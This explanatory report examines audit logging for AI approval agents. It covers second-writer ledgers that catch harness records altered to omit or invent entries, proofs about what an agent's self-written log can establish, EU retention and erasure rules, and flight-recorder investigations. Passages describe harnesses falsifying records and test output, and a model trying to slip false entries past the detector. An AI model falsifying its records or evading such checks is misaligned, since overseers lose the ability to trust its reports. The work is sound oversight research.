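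The rule is also lenient, since it accepts tool output that the harness itself saved. Only 16–22% of the models' citations pointed to text that the harness hadn't written. The models still named the cause of a failure in 74–91% of runs. A reader can therefore correctly explain what went wrong while overrating the evidence for it.

Asking a model directly whether a record is faithful helps detect invented entries. When the researchers asked Claude this about aider's record, it identified the false paragraph in all 14 runs, probably because the record had no test output to support it. But it objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful. A missing entry often leaves no visible sign in the record.

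Adding readers helps less when their misses are correlated. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent opinions a panel provides. If n readers' misses have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent readers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten readers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth less than two. Models from the same family are likely to have correlated misses.

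### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' solution is a *second writer*, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the second writer records events at those two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and the system logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both sets of entries go into an append-only *ledger* that the harness can't write to.

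A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one found only in the record was invented or rewritten. If an approver refuses a payment for one reason and the harness records an approval with a different reason, the program reports the refusal as missing and the approval as unsupported.

The program needs a few rules for each record format, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The comparison has to be mechanical because giving the models the ledger barely changed how much of their evidence was corroborated under the rule.

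| Test | Altered records reported | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 falsified aider runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | No fair figure, because the program could compare each altered copy with its original |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
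| The same fixed rules on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| A harness that also lies to the model | 11 of 11 | 0 of 14 |

The two rows with fixed rules are the best guide to how the method would perform in an audit. They include no false alarms in 140 unaltered records, not counting real omissions the program found, such as SWE-agent's lost calls. If the runs were independent, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 2% with 95% confidence, but the same fourteen tasks recur, so the runs aren't fully independent. Even a 2% rate would mean 20 false alarms a day at a thousand approvals a day. The program also flagged all 199 unaltered records it compared with the ledger of a run on a different task, so the low count isn't due to lax rules.

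The last row covers a harness that also deceives the model. The researchers changed a failing test's output into a passing one before it reached either the model or the record, so the model traffic contained the same false result. The other half of the ledger exposed the change because the system had logged the test program's exit code, which showed a failure.

In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to get false entries past the program. It succeeded only by reusing genuine text, and a tighter rule then prevented this.

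The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much, because some harnesses save their whole file at each step and the ledger kept every copy. For the 30 gigabytes of approver input a year estimated earlier, the ledger would take up about 32 gigabytes, or 83 if it kept every copy. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond per model call.

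The method has several limits:

- It can't verify the content of a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. The ledger has only the program's exit code.
- It doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. The proxy shows what the harness sent to the model, not whether it was true.
- The ledger doesn't treat text under 20 characters as a separate item to match. An approver's one-word verdict would fall below this minimum, so a company would have to match verdicts by request identifier.
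- Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The model provider's copies offer a check, and they matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in the three-harness test with GPT-5.5. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of calls.

All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to payment approvals.

### Three verdicts on a claim

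Finding a missing entry is easier than showing that none is missing. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider what an auditor may conclude about a general claim such as "a person approves every external email". Before checking the claim, the company and the auditor should agree on the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues had applied "undecidable" to single actions, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to whole claims.

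One example uses an invented policy, P-7, under which an agent may send an external email with an attachment only after a user has approved a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A company claims that its agent followed P-7 throughout March. Three systems keep logs: the agent, the authorization server that stores the grants, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails.

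| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the approval settings | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| B | All three logs agree on one email, and the server has the user's approval | This email meets P-7 |
| C | The gateway delivered an email, and the agent's interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violates P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
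| D | The company has lost the server's log, and the email has no reference to a grant | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows a fourth, with no grant | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person might have sent it from the same account |

In State D, the auditor shouldn't report a violation, because the grant may have existed. The lost log is a separate finding about the company's record-keeping. In State C, someone may have clicked "confirm", but a click in the agent's own interface isn't the grant that the policy requires.

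The paper also proves that the company could never establish its claim from the agent's log alone. Suppose the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants. In a second world, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

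If an agent writes its own log, the log could look the same whether the agent never sent a particular email or sent it and left it out. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't reveal the omission, because leaving out an email changes none of the entries they protect. Similarly, if only the agent's side records approvals, the log could look the same even if nobody approved anything.

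A claim is easier to refute, because one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of grants that doesn't cover it are enough.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it relies mostly on one premise, that an unapproved action can happen without changing any independent record. This premise is false if every email has to pass through a logging gateway that someone else runs, so a company can use the proof to identify where it needs a second party to write records.

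Zhao and colleagues also assume that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents them, yet the modified aider did invent an entry. Dropping this assumption only adds ways for the agent's log to be false, so the log is no more useful as proof. It also weakens the verdict in State C, which relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the email. If that entry could be false, the email would be as unresolved as the fourth one in State E.

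Another assumption is that the independent logs are accurate, and the verdict in State C also depends on a complete list of grants. An outside log can be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that observed 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the tool stopped reading at its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a partial read is correct for the bytes read, and anyone could sign it, but it covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

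The paper also assumes that the account holder made every approval from a signed-in account, which excludes the possibility of a stolen password. In the payment case, someone may have used ap-07's account to enter the fraudster's bank details without ap-07 knowing.

Finally, the proof concerns an auditor who must never be wrong. Real auditors accept a small risk of error, so a claim that is "undecidable" in this sense may still be very likely true. Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on real records.

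### The bank and the payment gateway

Zhao and colleagues advise companies to name a second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action and to compare the two sets of records routinely. For supplier payments, the obvious candidates are the bank and the payment gateway.

In the sample record, the gateway writes the entries, but it gets the approver's input and verdict from the harness. The gateway is therefore an independent writer only for what it handles itself, such as the payment it sends to the bank.

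| What an investigator wants to check | Payment gateway's log | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| The account and amount | Yes | Yes |
| Payments that went around the gateway | No | Yes |
| Whether a payment carried a valid approval code | Yes | The code itself, if it's in the reference line |
| Payments that the approver refused | Only if the harness reports them | No |
| What the approver received and answered | No | No |
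| Whether anyone phoned the supplier | No | No |

The company can check each payment on its bank statement against its approval records, and each approval against the statement, which accountants call reconciliation. If a payment has no approval record, either nobody approved it or the record is missing. If an approval has no payment, it may have expired unused, or somebody may have invented it.

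Suppose the company claims that its AI approver passed every supplier payment in May, and every payment on the statement has a matching approval record. These records still can't confirm or refute the claim, because the harness could have written "approve" and issued a valid code without calling the model. Neither the bank nor the gateway could detect this. The company would need a third record, either from a logging proxy between the harness and the approver or from the model's provider, with one "approve" for each payment. It would also have to list every bank account it uses to pay suppliers.

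The logging proxy still couldn't show whether the approver received true information. If the harness had given the approver an old copy of the supplier's file, the proxy would have accurately logged the old copy. An investigator would have to compare the logged copy with the accounting system's own change history.

The record of the phone call should come from yet another source, such as the telephone provider. The provider's records could show that someone at the company called a certain number for four minutes, but not what they discussed. If the fraudster had also replaced the phone number in the supplier's file, the call would have gone to the fraudster, so the investigator should check the number against an invoice from before the change.

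In a dispute with an outsider, such as the company's insurer, the bank's records are stronger evidence than the gateway's because the company runs the gateway. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes getting similar outside evidence from every service an agent calls. Each service would sign a receipt for the request it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt without the service's key. Figuera concedes that a service could collude with the company, and that services have no reason to issue receipts today. Banks already issue statements, so the company can start with those for payments. Figuera's receipts would contain only a hash of the request, so the company would still have to keep the original payment instruction.

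## How long records are kept and who may read them

An auditor can compare a payment log with the bank's records only while both still exist. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of some AI approvers, but the period is short and does not apply to most of the approvers described so far.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as the loan approver that refused Anna Berger. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online copy, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the systems once they are in use.

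Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for AI systems that approve loans, so their logs might comply without the full input or the model's version.

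The article doesn't require tamper evidence either. Courts accept ordinary business records and decide how much weight to give them, so a log that someone could alter without detection can still have value as evidence. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a log-signing tool, goes too far in arguing that such a log has none.

Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, covers providers. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents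 that financial services law already requires.

If a bank runs the AI approval system on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to keep. If the provider hosts the system, the bank and the provider each keep their own part of the logs. Neither has to keep details the system never recorded, and the logs may be deleted after six months.

By contrast, providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, as the software company Flux Point Studios notes in its guide to the Act. Seven months after a system refuses a request, its design could still be fully documented even if no record of the refusal remains.

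### When the duties begin

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. The dates below come from its official text on EUR-Lex.

| High-risk system | Start of the logging and retention duties |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
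| System already on the market by its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

The exemption for older systems is wide because it depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. A bank could install a loan-approval system in 2029 and not have to keep logs under the Act if the vendor had sold the first copy in 2026 and left the design unchanged. The regulation gives no test for whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change. This question will need an answer because providers often retire models.

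### Approvers outside the duties

Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It doesn't list paying a company's suppliers or reviewing its code, so the approver in the €48,000 case isn't high-risk, and neither, ordinarily, are Codex's Auto-review or Claude Code's classifier. An approver could still be part of a larger high-risk system, for example if it checks a recruiting agent's actions, including its rejections of applicants.

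Article 6(3) also excludes some systems in the listed areas if they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exclusion is hard to justify for a system whose verdict lets an action proceed. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see that assessment.

A separate test applies to safety components of products. Under the 2026 amendment, a component used only for convenience, efficiency or automation doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

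According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, deployers and providers that breach their duties under the Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company whose AI approver falls outside the Act has to base its retention period on sector rules, such as those for accounts and medical records, or on its own estimate of when it will need the record.

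### Choosing a retention period

That estimate has two parts, which are how long the harm takes to surface and how long afterwards somebody can bring a claim.

| Wrong approval | When the harm surfaces | Time limit for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment sent to a fraudster | Weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money | In Germany, usually three years from the end of that year |
| Code change that opens a security hole | Months or years later, when somebody exploits it | In Germany, usually three years from the end of the year in which the victim learns of it |
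| Command to a household appliance that starts a fire | The same day | Three years from when the victim knows of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer |
| Medical device setting that causes a slow injury | Years later | The same three years, with an outer limit of 25 years |

The time it takes to discover a wrong approval varies widely. If half of all wrong payments surface within two weeks, and half of the remainder in each further two weeks, only about one in 8,000 would still be undiscovered after six months. If the half-life for wrong code approvals is four months, about 35% would still be undiscovered after six months, 12.5% after a year and 1.6% after two years. A company can estimate its own half-life from past complaints, provided it includes complaints about decisions whose records it had already deleted.

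For supplier payments, the claim period matters more. Under the usual German limit, the company has until 31 December 2029 to sue the vendor of its AI approver over a payment made in May 2026. A claim filed against the company on the last day might take some weeks to arrive, so the company could keep all its 2026 payment approvals until the end of March 2030.

For the AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the amendment gives the office five years from an infringement to impose a fine. The logs that might prove the infringement must be kept for at least six months.

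### Claims for defective products

The last two rows of the table come from the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a company sells a home system in which an agent switches appliances on and off and an AI approver checks each command. The approver lets the agent turn on an oven in an empty flat, which starts a fire that injures a neighbour. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Nearly all the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs.

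If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The judge must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which, according to the directive's recitals, includes lacking a logging function that the law requires;
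- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case, the judge must presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* lists this last presumption among the main changes for claimants. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

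If the manufacturer routinely deleted its logs after six months, a court might not penalise a deletion that took place before the claim, because the duty to disclose covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. But the manufacturer would lose its best means of rebutting the other presumptions. If the approver had refused the command and the neighbour's landlord had overridden it, the manufacturer could no longer use the log to prove this.

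Claims normally expire ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market. The record of an approval given in year eight therefore needs to be kept for about two more years, except where injuries are slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, restarts the ten years. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. A firm that heavily fine-tunes somebody else's approval system and sells it might therefore become responsible for keeping the records.

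The company that lost €48,000 cannot claim under the directive, which compensates natural persons for injury, property damage and lost data, and excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business. Because there is no presumption of defect in such cases, a vendor has less reason to keep the records.

### The cost of one million approvals a year

This estimate assumes that each approval has an input of 20,000 tokens, or 80 kilobytes. It adds 4 kilobytes for the verdict, rationale and other fields, 0.5 kilobytes for hashes and signatures, and 300 kilobytes for a scanned invoice. A second writer's ledger adds about 91 kilobytes, using Dai and colleagues' ratio of 1.08. The total is 475.5 kilobytes per approval, or 475.5 gigabytes a year. The company keeps three copies and pays an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

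| Retention period | Data stored at any time, three copies | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.7 terabytes | $170 |
| Four years | 5.7 terabytes | $1,370 |
| Ten years | 14.3 terabytes | $3,420 |

Scanned invoices account for most of the total. Storing the records of an approver that reviews long coding sessions, with 200,000 tokens of input and no images, would cost about $12,000 a year at ten years' retention. These figures leave out the staff who run the storage and answer requests for records, who will probably cost far more. Even so, the price of storage is a weak reason to delete approval records after six months.

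### The duty to delete

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose (*data minimisation*) and to delete it when that purpose ends. Article 17 lets people demand erasure in some circumstances. The AI Act leaves these rules almost entirely intact, and the 2026 amendment restates this.

Approval records contain personal data. The input for a loan refusal includes the applicant's income and debts, and even the Harlow Castings record includes the user accounts of two employees. Investigators most want the full copy of the input, but that is also the part of the record that data protection law is most likely to require the company to delete.

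Article 17 has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs to bring or defend legal claims. Once the logging duties begin, Berger's bank could refuse to erase a high-risk system's logs for the first six months. After that, it would have to explain why it still needed them. The possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every record forever, but a retention period tied to an actual time limit for bringing claims is easier to defend.

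The company can also set a different retention period for each field. It could keep the verdict, the policy version and the times for ten years, since they reveal little about anyone, and delete the full input after four. In tamper-evident storage, however, deleting text from a chained entry would make the chain look as if somebody had tampered with it.

### Destroying the key

Encryption offers a way around this:

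1. The software generates a random key for each approval record and encrypts the personal parts with it.
2. It stores the key in a separate system and puts the encrypted text in the log.
3. The hash chain covers the encrypted text and the fields that stay readable.
4. When the retention period ends, or somebody has a valid claim to erasure, the company destroys that one key.
5. The software adds an entry to the log with the time, the reason and the person who authorised the destruction.

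Once the company deletes the key, nobody can read the encrypted text, but the text stays where it was, so every hash still matches. This also works for backups and write-once storage, where the company can't remove the text. A million 32-byte keys take only 32 megabytes. But the company has to control the backups of the keys, because a copy from last month would make the text readable again.

The system prompt and the policy usually contain no personal data, so the company can leave the single shared copy of each unencrypted.

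*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a related method in an authorisation program that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine. The program encrypts messages, arguments and results with a single master key. When a record's retention period ends, the program erases the encrypted text but keeps the row, and it records the erasure in the hash chain. The chain can still be verified because the row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content instead of the encrypted text.

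Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the procedure deletes the encrypted text and keeps the key. An old database backup would still hold that text, and anyone with the master key could read it. Destroying the master key would erase every record at once. Giving each record its own key avoids both problems. The program's 58 automated tests all pass, including those for erasure, but they check that the software works as designed, not whether a regulator would accept the result.

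A retained digest can also reveal the data it was made from. If the bank is known, a Dutch account number has at most ten billion possible values, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so a separate, plain hash of a supplier's account number offers little protection. The software should therefore mix a random value into each hash and destroy that value along with the key. Readable fields can expose personal data too. In aiAuthZ, the stated reason for a refusal can include the file path that triggered it, and a similar reason for a blocked email might include someone's address.

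After the company has destroyed the key for approval 8841, an investigator is in this position:

| Question | What the investigator can still establish |
|---|---|
| Did the company's log contain an approval at 14:03? | Yes, and a checkpoint shows that nobody has changed the entry since |
| What was the verdict, and under which policy? | Yes, if those fields were outside the encrypted part |
| Does a copy of the input from elsewhere match? | Only if the hash of the readable text and its random value both survive |
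| Did the approver receive the new account? | No |
| Would the model approve the payment again? | No, because there is no input to rerun |
| Who destroyed the key, and why? | The stated reason and the person named in the log |

Once an input is erased, no one can tell whether a rule that depends on it was met. The company can reduce this loss by checking its rules before destroying the key and keeping the answers, such as "account changed within 30 days: yes" and "phone call: none", which contain no names or account numbers. Later readers can't check these answers, so an outside auditor should test a sample and sign the result before the company destroys the key.

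Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is not fully settled. France's data protection authority said in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that destroying a key has effects close to those of erasure, but it did not treat the two as the same.

### Who may read the record

The deployer can read the logs it holds, but its access to records on the model provider's servers depends largely on its contract. The amended AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's provider, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A bank that buys a finished approval system is not its maker, so the bank has to negotiate access itself.

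The model provider receives the whole input with each request and may keep it for a time under its own terms. By default, OpenAI keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The provider may therefore still have a readable copy after a company destroys its own encryption key.

A person affected by a decision can obtain her own data under the GDPR and, for some high-risk systems, an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. She usually can't demand the full log because it may contain other people's data and trade secrets. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act and has access to records she can't see.

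Deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with these authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies also keep any existing powers to ask a company directly.

The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. It would probably supervise Codex's Auto-review. The office can inspect premises, copy records and seal them, and it can order a company to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could stop a scheduled deletion before anyone has gone to court.

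Within the company, the person who can destroy keys should not be the person whose decisions the records cover.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

Courts can override a deletion schedule much more broadly. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used it to avoid paywalls might delete their conversations. At the time, OpenAI removed deleted chats within 30 days.

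On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or API customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved.

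Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI preserved were not involved in the dispute. A company that used an OpenAI model to approve supplier invoices that summer could have deleted its copy of the model's output on schedule while OpenAI kept its own under a court order. In a separate ruling in the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Someone else can likewise use a company's log as evidence, even if the company kept it for its own defence.

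The deletion software therefore needs a *legal hold*, a flag that stops it from destroying particular keys until a named person removes the flag. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be well before anyone files a claim. If a party destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them. In the payment case, the company should place a hold on approval 8841, and on every other payment to that account, on the day Harlow Castings asks where its money is.

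## Flight recorders and accident investigation

A legal hold helps only if somebody places it before the software destroys the record. Airlines have the same problem with the *cockpit voice recorder*, which records over its oldest audio. The other "black box" on an airliner, the *flight data recorder*, stores measurements such as altitude and engine power. Designers of logs for AI systems often use these two devices as a model, and Bindschaedler and colleagues named their recorder after the devices.

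### What the two recorders capture

The US rule *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, in the eCFR, lists 91 parameters, beginning with time, altitude and airspeed. The number an airliner must record depends on when it was built.

| Date of manufacture | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 October 1991 | The first 18 or 22, depending on its equipment |
| After 11 October 1991 | The first 34 |
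| After 18 August 2000 | The first 57 |
| After 19 August 2002 | The first 88 |
| Boeing 737s after 18 August 2000 | Also the last four, on control forces and the rudder system |

Most airliners must also record any other parameter on the list that a connected sensor already supplies, as far as the recorder has room.

The list often pairs a command with its result. For example, it includes both the pilot's pressure on the rudder pedals and the rudder's position, so an investigator can tell whether the pilot moved the rudder or it moved by itself. The sample approval record pairs the proposed payment with the executed one for the same reason.

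Pilots don't choose what the flight data recorder stores. It must run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation. The airline must also establish how each recorded value corresponds to the real quantity across its full range.

The voice recorder picks up radio calls, conversation and background noise through a microphone that usually hangs above the pilots. Investigators can use the sounds alone to work out engine speed or when the landing gear moved, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

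Its technical standards for both recorders adopt an industry specification for crash survival. The memory must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and 30 days under 6,000 metres of water. A beacon helps searchers find the data recorder under water.

### Why close calls disappear

The first voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound. Later ones keep two hours and then record over the oldest part. If a crash cuts the power, the last two hours survive. After a close call, though, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, so it often records over the incident before somebody switches it off, usually by pulling a circuit breaker.

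In its 2025 report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. Ten of the 22 involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway where it shouldn't be.

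In July 2017, an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, came down to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach. The case led the NTSB to recommend, in 2018, recorders that keep 25 hours.

International and European rules already required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large aircraft built from 2021. The FAA proposed its own rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska Airlines accident. Congress wrote the requirement into law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule in February 2026. The rule applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. The 2024 law gives airlines until May 2030 to refit their existing fleets.

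The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on the roughly 23,000 aircraft already flying would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone, which is one reason the FAA left those aircraft out of its own rule.

A 25-hour recording suits aviation because an airline usually learns of a close call within a day, but it would be too short for payments. Harlow Castings asked for its money two weeks after the approval.

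### Following one investigation

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a *door plug* blew out of its left side. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit the airline doesn't use. The crew landed safely, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries.

The conservative site Townhall quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy telling reporters that the flight data recorder helped investigators narrow the search area for the missing panel. A Portland teacher found the panel, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

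The investigators then examined the panel and the frame around the hole. Nobody found the four bolts that should have stopped the panel from sliding upward. The NTSB concluded that the panel had moved upward by fractions of an inch over earlier flights until it slipped past the fittings that held it in place. A routine preflight inspection couldn't have detected the movement.

No recorder on the aircraft could show when the bolts had gone missing, so the investigators went to the factory's records. Workers there had removed the bolts to open the panel and reach some rivets. A photograph from Boeing shows the panel closed again with bolts missing. The investigators drew up a timeline of when the panel was open and closed, and marked the periods they couldn't settle as undetermined.

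Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever workers undid an installation that inspectors had already accepted. Nobody created one, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the panel. The missing record left a gap in the evidence, and it also meant that nothing prompted Boeing to inspect the panel after the work. The phone-call field in the payment record could likewise have stopped the payment.

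The voice recorder had nothing from the flight. Alaska's manual told crews to pull the circuit breaker soon after securing the aircraft, if possible, but the crew didn't, and two hours had passed by the time maintenance staff got there. Air traffic control records its own radio traffic, including the crew's calls to controllers, but the recording of conversations inside the aircraft was lost.

The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to reach each other over the aircraft's internal phone and failed. Without the recording, the NTSB couldn't determine whether anything besides the noise was to blame, or whether the remedy should be new equipment, a different procedure or more training. It could still establish the accident's probable cause, which lay in Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. Alaska has since made its dispatch and maintenance staff share the pilots' responsibility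 for saving recordings.

### Four minutes without a recording

Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Muan in South Korea from Bangkok on 29 December 2024 when it hit a flock of birds. It landed without its wheels down, ran off the runway and struck a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. Two of the 181 people aboard survived, both cabin crew.

The times below come from two news reports, one in Chinese from Sing Tao Headline, *济州航空空难｜黑盒揭班机遇非一般鸟击 机师喊「重飞」6秒即撞5万只巴鸭* (2026), and one in Russian from Мой ГОРОД, *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*.

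| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58:11 | The first officer sees birds below the aircraft |
| 8:58:20 | The crew breaks off the landing |
| 8:58:26 | The voice recorder picks up the sound of the bird strike |
| 8:58:45 | The crew shuts down the left engine |
| 8:58:50 | Both recorders stop |
| 8:58:56 | The crew sends a Mayday call |
| 9:02:57 | The aircraft hits the concrete structure |

The recorders missed the last four minutes and seven seconds, including the Mayday call. Evidence of the call has to come from the ground, so the control tower is a second writer in Dai and colleagues' sense. But the tower could record only what the crew transmitted. Landing gear position, hydraulic pressure and the state of the electrical supply are on the American parameter list, and there are no recorded values for them from those four minutes.

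Aircraft recorders depend on the aircraft's power, and several media outlets reported that this aircraft had no independent battery for its voice recorder, according to The Korea Times (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Black box storage becomes difficult when both engines fail* explains that South Korea requires a battery that lasts 9 to 11 minutes, but only on aircraft introduced after 1 January 2018. A working battery would have kept the voice recorder running for the rest of the flight, but an expert quoted in the article says a battery wouldn't have worked on this aircraft without changes to other equipment.

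Investigators had seen this problem in 2002, when a Garuda Indonesia 737 lost both engines in a thunderstorm over Java and both recorders stopped, according to Claims Journal's *Crashed Jeju Jet’s Black Box Failure Shows Gap in Power Systems* (2025). Nearly everyone survived that landing in a river, including the pilots, who could describe what had happened, but the Jeju pilots died.

Nearly two years later, the cause is still officially undetermined. In January 2026 a member of parliament released interim findings that include a simulation of the landing without the concrete structure in the aircraft's path. In it, the aircraft slides about 770 metres and stops, possibly with everyone alive. The findings also state that neither engine had a defect before the accident and that one kept running until impact. *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (95.5 WSB,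 2026) reports that investigators had planned to announce in 2025 that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine. The investigators called off a hearing that December, partly because bereaved families opposed it. In November 2026 they were preparing to explain their factual report to the families before the end of the year, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *제주항공 참사 조사 결과 연내 보고…한 총리 "유족과 소통*.

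A government inquiry also found that debris from the site, with human remains in it, lay neglected for more than a year. It asked for reprimands for 12 people, six of them from the investigation board, according to KBS World's *Investigators Blame Poor Leadership for Inadequate Recovery Efforts*.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the rules for accident investigations. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can still pursue the people involved in separate proceedings.

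The separation has a practical purpose, since people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet. According to the NTSB, fear of reprisal would have discouraged any Boeing worker who knew more about the door panel from coming forward.

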